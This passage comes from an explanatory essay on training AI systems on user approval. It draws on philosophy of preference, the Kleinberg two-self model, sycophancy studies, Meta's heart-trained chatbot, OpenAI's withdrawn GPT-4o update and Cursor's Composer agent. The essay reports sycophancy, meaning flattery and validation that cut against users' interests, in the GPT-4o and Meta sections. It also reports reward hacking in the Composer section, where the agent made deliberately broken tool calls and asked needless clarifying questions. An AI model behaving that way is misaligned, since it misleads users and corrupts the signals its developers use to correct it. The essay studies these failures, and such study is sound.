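The more serious problem arises when a suggestion's features affect how carefully people check it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users accept 90% of wrong answers in polished prose but only 85% of correct answers in plain prose. Training would then favour the polished wrong answers, and more data would only make the estimate of that false advantage more precise. In the earlier choice model, polish would add a pull towards accepting. Writers in Bhat and colleagues' study described such a pull, though the study didn't measure how often it led them to accept something false.

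### When mistakes are easy to see

Acceptance should track quality better when mistakes show up immediately and the person who accepted them has to deal with the consequences. For example, an editor may underline a misspelled function name in a suggestion before the programmer moves on. If the code crashes the first time it runs, the programmer has to fix it, which gives them a reason to check the next suggestion.

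Suppose users still accept 95% of good suggestions but now accept only 10% of bad ones. If 90% of suggestions are good, an acceptance would raise the chance that a suggestion is good to 98.8%, and a rejection would lower it to 33%. Both responses would then be useful for training.

The METR trial fits this argument. The developers were experts on their projects, and other contributors usually reviewed their work before it was merged. They read most of the AI's code closely and rejected more than half of what it produced. The essay writers faced no consequences for accepting a sentence they only half agreed with. This comparison is only suggestive, since the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and models.

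There is also some broader evidence that acceptance reflects value to users. Mozannar and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 Copilot users in which how productive people felt correlated reasonably well with how often they accepted suggestions. METR's results are a reason not to treat those feelings as a measure of time saved, but people can overestimate the benefit and still be right about which tools or suggestions help them more.

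A programmer's acceptance can be good evidence about one feature of the code and poor evidence about another. A programmer who accepts a function and runs it successfully learns that it works on the input they tried, but may learn nothing about whether it is secure. A security flaw may also harm the program's users rather than the programmer who accepted the code.

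## When does a choice differ from what the person endorses?

Even if a user reads and understands every suggestion and never presses the wrong key, their acceptances might not show what they value. A smoker who is trying to quit may ask an assistant for the nearest open shop, check the answer and go there to buy cigarettes. The answer was correct and the smoker wanted it, but they may wish they hadn't wanted it.

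### Defining preference by choice

Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, doesn't allow for a difference between what a person chooses and what they endorse. If someone takes A when they could have had B, the theory treats them as preferring A. It requires only consistency, so the same person shouldn't take B on another day when A is available. If their choices are consistent enough, an economist can rank the options so that the person always takes the highest-ranked one on offer. On a strict reading of the theory, "preference" means only that ranking.

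In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) link the theory to behaviourism, the view that statements about preferences and beliefs only redescribe what people do. They defend mentalism, which holds that preferences are real states that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain what physicists measure. A developer who only wants to predict acceptances can ignore this dispute. But if a developer claims that training on acceptances gives people what they want, behaviourism makes the claim true by definition, so users' regret could not be evidence against it.

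The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a careful user lets an agent run a clean-up script because, according to the manual, it deletes only temporary files. The manual is wrong, and the script deletes their photos. The user made no slip, yet they didn't prefer to lose the photos. A defender of revealed preference theory could reply that the user chose "a script that deletes temporary files". But that description requires knowing what the user believed, and the theory was supposed to do without hidden mental states such as beliefs. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

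The economist Amartya Sen raises a different problem, that people sometimes act from duty. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second points out that this is the one he got. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, and his annoyance shows that he would have been giving something up. Sen calls this kind of motive "commitment".

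An employee may accept the legal disclaimer that an assistant adds to every email because company policy requires it. Someone else may accept "Best regards" out of habit, having signed letters that way for twenty years. A model trained on these acceptances could learn to add disclaimers to personal messages too.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects Sen's separation of duty and preference. He treats a preference as a person's overall ranking of the options, which can reflect everything they think matters, including their duties. By that definition, the employee does prefer to include the disclaimer. But a developer would still need to know why the employee chose it to predict what they want in a private letter. Revealed preference theory still has some defenders, but Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that three strategies for rehabilitating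 it all fail.

### Wanting to want something

The smoker's problem is a conflict between desires, rather than a false belief or a duty. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described it in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes having a desire from wanting to have it. A first-order desire is for something in the world, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, and the most important kind is wanting a particular desire to determine how one acts.

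Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain. Another is happy to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third has cravings but no view about whether to act on them. All three take the drug, so a record of their behaviour would not show that only the second endorses taking it.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), who propose building recommender systems on language models, draw a similar distinction between revealed preferences and "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, enough self-control and a richer set of options. The last condition matters for an assistant that shows a single suggestion. A user may endorse accepting a competent paragraph when it is the only option, but would have rejected it if they had also seen a better one.

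It isn't obvious why a second-order desire should have more authority than a first-order one. Gary Watson pointed out in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that someone could have a third desire about it. A person's wish that they wanted to read poetry may also come only from thinking they ought to. Frankfurt's distinction shows that a choice can fail to express what someone endorses, but it doesn't show that people always find their real wishes by reflecting.

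### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this kind of conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it to please the guest, who keeps eating while hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Like the host, the platform in the model wants to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

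The user sees one item after another. After each item, an impulsive self continues automatically with probability *p*, whatever the user would want on reflection. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also uses up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere, which is the value of the outside option. The average visit then works out as

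number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time the user wanted to spend. The second covers the extra time the impulsive self adds, during which the user gains nothing and loses *W* per item. The reflective self knows how visits usually go, so the user stays away if the benefit would be negative.

The model carries over to a chatbot that ends each reply with an offer to do something more. Suppose somebody asks it for help preparing for a job interview. A useful reply is worth 3, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and the user wants four replies on average (q = 0.75). Each visit ends when they turn down an offer, so longer visits mean a higher acceptance rate. The table compares five designs with invented numbers:

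| Design | p | q | v | Replies per visit | Offers accepted | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offers | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 75% | 8 |
| Tempting offers | 0.8 | 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 87.5% | 4 |
| Very tempting offers | 0.89 | 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 92% | 0 |
| Replies stay useful for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 3 | 8 | 87.5% | 16 |
| One answer spread over many replies | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 90% | 5 |

Tempting offers halve the benefit to the user, while longer-lasting usefulness doubles it. Both raise the acceptance rate from 75% to 87.5% and lead to the same average number of replies, so the developer could not tell them apart by these measures.

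With the very tempting offers, the user is about to give up on the chatbot. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the setting that maximises time spent leaves the user with no benefit, and making the content any more tempting causes the user to quit. A developer who gradually made the offers more tempting would see usage rise steadily and then drop to zero, with no warning in the data.

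The last row shows that the same problem can arise without inner conflict. A chatbot that spreads one good answer over ten replies gets more acceptances because the user needs more replies to finish what they came to do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging design is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more tempting or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

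Temptation isn't always bad, however. Suppose a friendlier tone makes the replies both more pleasant and harder to leave, so that v = 3 + p. The user then does best at p = 0.5, with five replies and a benefit of 9, more than the plain version gives. But a developer who maximised the number of replies would raise p to about 0.92, and the user would read almost 16 replies per visit and gain nothing.

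Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement gives the user nearly the greatest possible benefit when nothing on offer is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable per item. For example, suppose *p* never exceeds 0.05, *v* stays within 0.1 of 3, and visits under the best design average four replies. By their formula, maximising engagement would then reduce the user's benefit by less than 1, from roughly 8. Code completion probably comes closer to these conditions than a chatbot does, since few people feel tempted to keep accepting code. But completions vary a lot in value, so the second condition is doubtful even there.

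The model leaves out the possibility that users don't know how their visits usually go. Someone who underestimates the platform's pull could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones.

### What people rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this kind of gap in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 according to three risks:

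- Distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that the government is following them.
- Distorted value judgements, such as when a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
- Distorted actions, as when a user has Claude write their messages to a partner and sends them unchanged.

The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or whether they acted against them. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

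Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, the share stayed above average.

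The low ratings for harmful actions are less informative than they look. The classifier recognised these actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The result for false beliefs is more worrying, because developers can't use ratings to find mistakes that users haven't noticed. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

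The study doesn't show that people prefer disempowering answers to better ones. Only some users rate conversations, and those who come for reassurance may rate more generously. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues did find the same pattern across different topics, so topic alone doesn't explain it.

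It is also unclear how much these ratings would affect a trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the model neither reproduced nor counteracted the apparent preference for such answers among users who gave ratings.

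### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can supply the comparison that those ratings lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what a user had done or planned to do, and found that on general requests for advice the models did so 48% more often than people. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

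Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such approval does to those who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to treat the user's behaviour as justified or to treat it as unjustified. The table shows how the supportive version changed people's average answers, compared with the critical one:

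| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9–15% higher | 9% higher |

People who discussed a real conflict with the supportive chatbot were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained on any of these reactions would reward the version that made people less willing to apologise. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had a similar fault.

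Participants often described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "honest". They gave a high rating to what they took for an impartial opinion that happened to favour them, which illustrates Hausman's point about beliefs. They rated the chatbot before the researchers told them it had instructions to take their side, so the ratings can't show whether participants would have stood by them once they knew.

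The size of these effects is hard to interpret. The experiments had no neutral version, so the effects of support and criticism can't be separated. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" answers as approval. The real conflicts also had no independent verdict on who was at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, especially as the critical chatbot was instructed to find fault with them regardless.

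Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, questioned the comparison with human judgements. Cheng and colleagues accepted in reply that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had used the judgements of strangers with no stake in the dispute, because many people treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. But someone may want an AI to take their side as a friend would, and may still want that on reflection.

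### Is there a true preference behind the choice?

Frankfurt's distinction and the two-self model both suggest that people have wishes with more authority than their choices. The economist Robert Sugden and his co-authors Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux doubt that such wishes generally exist. Their paper *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises economists who picture a person as a rational agent inside an error-prone shell and hope to find the agent's true preferences by removing the errors.

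Infante and colleagues consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They ask what this customer would want with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. The customer might still want cake more when it is in front of them. No rule of logic forbids a desire from depending on where the cake is, so this isn't an error of reasoning. Removing every error may therefore still leave the customer with no single preference between the two. Likewise, a user who accepts blunt criticism in the morning and reassurance at night might not be making a mistake either time.

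If people have no true preference, a company that overrides their choices in the name of one is imposing its own view of what is good for them. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1960s system called "Do What I Mean", which corrected mistakes in users' commands. Critics complained that its corrections reflected what its designer, Warren Teitelman, would have meant by those commands.

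Lyngs and colleagues present the dispute as an invented argument between technology executives. One, a libertarian, finds it disrespectful to override people's present desires in favour of "ideal" ones that a company has inferred. Another proposes minimising the regret people feel about their past choices. A third answers that regret is an imperfect guide too, since people who regret one choice might have regretted the alternative even more. Delayed ratings face the same difficulty, because a developer who asks users again a week later needs a reason to give the later answer more weight.

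The objection is especially strong when the company deciding what users really want also profits when they use its product. An acceptance is at least something the user did, whereas the company could attribute almost anything to the user's "true" self. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad, even after long reflection, that Claude wrote one for them.

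Sugden's *The Community of Advantage* (2018) proposes a different standard, that it is good for people to have more opportunities to get what they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. This standard doesn't justify maximising acceptance, because a chatbot that learned to show only flattering answers would raise its ratings while removing the user's opportunity to choose a frank one. Sugden's view seems to favour letting users choose openly between the two and respecting their choice. Turning off the chatbot's tempting offers is also a choice, and a developer can respect it without a theory of the user's true self.

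*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, also denies that a person's values form a single ranking for a machine to discover. It argues that people build their preferences out of values, and that some values can't be traded off on one scale. Someone choosing between honesty and loyalty to a friend, for example, may have no fixed way to weigh one against the other. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't conclude that an assistant should follow people's choices. They want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

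We already judge professionals by standards other than their clients' approval. A doctor should listen to patients and respect their refusals, but a doctor whose patients are all satisfied may still be a bad one. A developer could similarly write down what a good adviser does and train the model to do it, using acceptances as evidence of whether the advice was useful and clear. This avoids guessing at each user's hidden wishes, but someone still has to write the standards, and if the developer does so alone, the approach is again open to the objection that it is paternalistic.

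Suppose a user asks whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding, and gives a thumbs up to an answer that blames the friend. If preference is just choice, the developer should train the model to give more answers like that one. On the two-self view, the developer should first find out whether the user would still approve after thinking it over. Sugden's view suggests that the model should offer both comfort and criticism and let the user decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask what a good adviser owes someone in the user's position, which probably includes mentioning the friend's side.

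Sugden's argument is a good reason not to replace the user's choice with a guess about their true self, but a weaker reason to train on the thumbs up. If the user mistook the answer for an impartial verdict, they didn't get what they thought they were choosing, and we can say so without knowing their true preferences. Training on the rating also changes the answers other people get, including those who would have wanted to hear the friend's side. The developer could reasonably let each user choose how gentle the advice is, while requiring every version to be honest about who may have been hurt.

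## What happened when products were optimised for user approval?

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each trained a product on users' reactions and described what went wrong. Meta ran the best-controlled experiment, training the same chatbot three times and varying only how much users' approval counted.

### Meta's hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about one message in a thousand, so a reward model could predict "no heart" every time and almost always be right. Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million examples in which a tenth of the messages had a heart. In 85% of comparisons, the resulting reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without.

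Some of that success may come from recognising the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. Hearts are more common in chats where users bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, so the topic alone helps predict them. But another experiment suggests that labels on single answers can still teach a model to compare answers. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining ones good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the full pairs.

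The reward model was also good at predicting how users would respond to a new version of the chatbot. The researchers took ten versions that Meta had already tested on users and averaged the reward model's scores for each on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had observed in the rate of hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the result didn't show whether the predictions would hold for a model trained to score well on the reward model.

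Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, each with three reward models. Two scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the third predicted hearts, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write the highest-scoring one. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

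| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users clearly left more hearts. The 95% confidence interval for the larger increase runs from about 19% to 37%, though the interval for the smaller one starts just above zero. The larger increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

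Helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because they come from a reward model whose scale has no natural zero. The differences between scores are more meaningful. By the standard formula for comparing two answers, the drop of 0.25 means a rater would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, and the drop of 0.07 means about 52%.

The most visible change was in tone, as replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by at most 2%. The rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

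The model also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. At a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question such as "How can I help you further?"

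However, the goodbyes explain little of the gain. If replies containing "bye" earn twice as many hearts as average, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. A change in personality is harder to measure than the number of goodbyes, and Han and colleagues say that reading examples and running a sentiment classifier can't give them an accurate picture of the subtler changes.

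The reward model's predictions remained fairly accurate under training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The two versions had therefore learned to produce answers that drew more hearts from users, and the mistake was treating a heart as a measure of a good answer.

Han and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model's bias against proper refusals by filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe behaviour. This barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward, which held the rise in unsafe answers to less than 1.5 percentage points.

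To limit the goodbyes, the researchers compared the different weights. They saw no repeated farewells at 0.1, although "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as before. Each reward model in their experiment had its own set of prompts, so there was apparently no penalty for a pointless, unhelpful farewell on a hearts prompt. The researchers also proposed rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer has a high helpfulness score. The model could then still earn a reward for saying goodbye at the end of a chat, but not in response to "hello".

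It is also unclear whether the extra hearts meant more satisfied users. Meta chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use, but that link may exist because cheerful people both leave hearts and come back. If so, persuading everyone to leave more hearts wouldn't bring anyone back. Han and colleagues don't report whether the versions trained on hearts improved retention.

### A second team at Meta

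Another Meta team was less optimistic about training on reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict several responses, including thumbs up, thumbs down, hearts and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

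- Users often skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. The reward model therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.
- Positive reactions are more common in some uses than in others, for example romantic role-play compared with image generation. The reward model can make good predictions by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
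- The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The team instead used comparisons by trained annotators as its main reward. It kept the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, but only to help choose which sample answers to train on. This limits how far training can optimise the model for those predictions.

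One failed version, V12, influenced that decision. A reward model scored V12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta tested V12 on users, use per active user fell by 2.9%. V12 had learned to score well with the reward model on familiar conversations without becoming more engaging. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, a limit based on its experience with a few versions.

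Nie and colleagues wanted more people to use the characters, and to use them more. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions they released to the public did better on both measures. The team distrusted clicks as a training reward but used people's behaviour to judge the finished model. This test protects against a faulty reward model, but it can't show whether the extra use was good for anyone.

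### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

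OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several rewards, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

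An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward puts a frank answer 0.4 points ahead of a flattering one. If the thumbs reward favours the flattering answer by 0.25, the frank one still leads by 0.15. If another change favours the flattering answer by 0.2, the frank one still leads when that change is made on its own. But with both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training makes the model more flattering. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately and then combines them, so it could miss this kind of problem.

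OpenAI is cautious about the cause for a similar reason. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the problem. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account has no equivalent of Meta's three versions, so outsiders can't tell how sycophantic the update would have been without the thumbs reward.

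In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the teams investigating the failure blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

However, the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The reward added in April can't explain the March version's sycophancy. User feedback could still have contributed, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, lists thumbs up and thumbs down among the signals the company uses to shape its models in general.

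### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the April update on a small group of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The update also did well in automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

The Model Behavior team, whose job was to judge the model's character, warned that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. In its milder published account, OpenAI said that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" and that others worried more about tone and style. The company chose to rely on favourable numbers over these impressions.

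The user test was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the product, so it rewarded much the same kind of approval as the training had. A model that had become better at pleasing people would therefore do well on it. Meta's reward model had also correctly predicted higher user approval, and there too the extra approval came with worse answers.

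Once everyone had the update, users noticed the problem within a weekend. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday.

The people who complained were ChatGPT's most vocal users and may not have been typical. But the same person might also approve of the answers and object to the model, because a thumbs up applies to only one answer. It can be pleasant to hear that your idea is brilliant, but the praise means less once you learn that the chatbot gives it to everybody. People could make that comparison when they shared their conversations, but a thumbs up doesn't record it.

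### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. Most of these promises concern how OpenAI checks a model after training. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in training and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

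OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't explain what had changed, or whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still served as a reward signal.

OpenAI added that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Tracking return visits is weak protection against sycophancy, because the withdrawn update had done well on daily returns. A longer test might show that people tire of flattery, or that some grow attached to it.

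GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Customers can now choose a friendlier or more candid personality, which is close to what Sugden's view seems to support.

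A company can also optimise for approval without using it as a training reward. In April, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety with users, and released the one that users liked most. Choosing among a handful of versions changes a model much less than thousands of training steps do, but the effect accumulates if a company does this with every update and bases each new model on the previous winner.

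### Cursor's Composer

Flattery is less useful for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, because its code has to run. Cursor had already trained its completion model on acceptances, and in 2026 it described a similar method for the agent. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from sessions, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, run a set of tests and release the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so most of the data come from the version being trained or one very close to it.

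In a live comparison, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or the margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints. Still, the two results support each other, since a model that was only better at avoiding complaints wouldn't necessarily write code that people keep.

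This training supplements a much larger process. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the agent by reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, where the company can score the resulting code directly.

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without helping users. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

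Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An attempt with a valid call then earns −0.6 on average. A broken call receives neither a reward nor a penalty, because Cursor discards the example, so it can't directly teach the model to make more broken calls. Training probably encourages them indirectly. Penalties for failed attempts make valid calls on hard tasks less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including broken calls.

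Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. In the example above, a broken call would then earn −1, so even a poor attempt, at −0.6, would score higher.

The second trick was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Programmers do want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Composer kept asking more questions and making fewer edits.

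Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they undo it, and a question scores 0. Asking then has a higher expected score than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. This holds however many questions the user has already answered, which may be what Jackson and colleagues mean by "the incentive never reverses". If each question instead scored −0.4, asking would have the higher expected score only when the chance was below 30%.

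The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the new formula. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists separate tests for how the agent handles ambiguous requests and for whether it edits code when it should only answer a question. Because the tests catch opposite errors, together they would reveal an agent that asks too much or too little.

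The same reward of 0 is about right for Cursor's completion model when it shows nothing, because the programmer keeps typing as before. But when an agent asks a needless question, the user has to stop and answer it, and the task is still unfinished.

### Users' tastes and developers' rules

Some of these failures came from what users liked, and others from how developers turned their responses into rewards. One way to separate them is to imagine a perfect log that records every reaction and what prompted it.

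| Failure | What users did | How it became a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Often preferred agreeable answers | Added to the other rewards, which lost influence |
| Low scores for refusals at Meta | Rarely left a heart on a refusal | A missing heart counted as 0 |
| Goodbyes at Meta | Left hearts as they ended conversations | The last message got all the credit |
| Broken tool calls in Composer | Saw the agent fail | Cursor discarded the example |
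| Needless questions in Composer | Had no edit to keep or undo | No edit meant no penalty |

Accurate records of users' responses would still have favoured flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side, and the researchers recorded those ratings correctly. Refusals are a mixed case, because counting silence as 0 exaggerates how much people dislike them, but some people do want the dangerous instructions.

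The chatbot's goodbyes came mostly from how hearts were converted into a reward. Users seem to have left hearts because they had enjoyed a conversation, but the reward model associated the hearts with farewells. No user had indicated that they wanted the chatbot to say goodbye in response to gibberish. Logging each heart as credit for the whole conversation would have removed much of the incentive to say goodbye.

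Composer's failures came entirely from how Cursor converted user responses into rewards. Users didn't want broken tool calls, but Cursor's rules didn't count their displeasure. Such rules can also change how often a model asks clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues found that rewarding thumbs up discouraged a chatbot from asking them, while Cursor's reward led an agent to ask too many. People may well want about the same number of questions from both, but Meta's signal credited a later message instead of the question, and Cursor's had no penalty for interrupting the user.

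Some habits come from neither source. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text their reward model scored, so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the conversations in the training prompts, since a language model tends to copy the style of earlier messages. A developer who sees a habit spreading therefore can't assume that users wanted it.

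Faults in how user responses are converted into a training signal are easier to repair, once found, than faults in what users approve of. Cursor removed a fault of the first kind by changing how it handled one type of record. OpenAI couldn't have removed the flattery by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more accurately, because the ratings already reflected what people liked. It had to decide how much weight to give other things, and some users disagreed with its decision.

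### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live responses creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any step between a user's action and the reward, but they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done. If the reward captures what users want, they argue, a higher reward means a better model "by definition".

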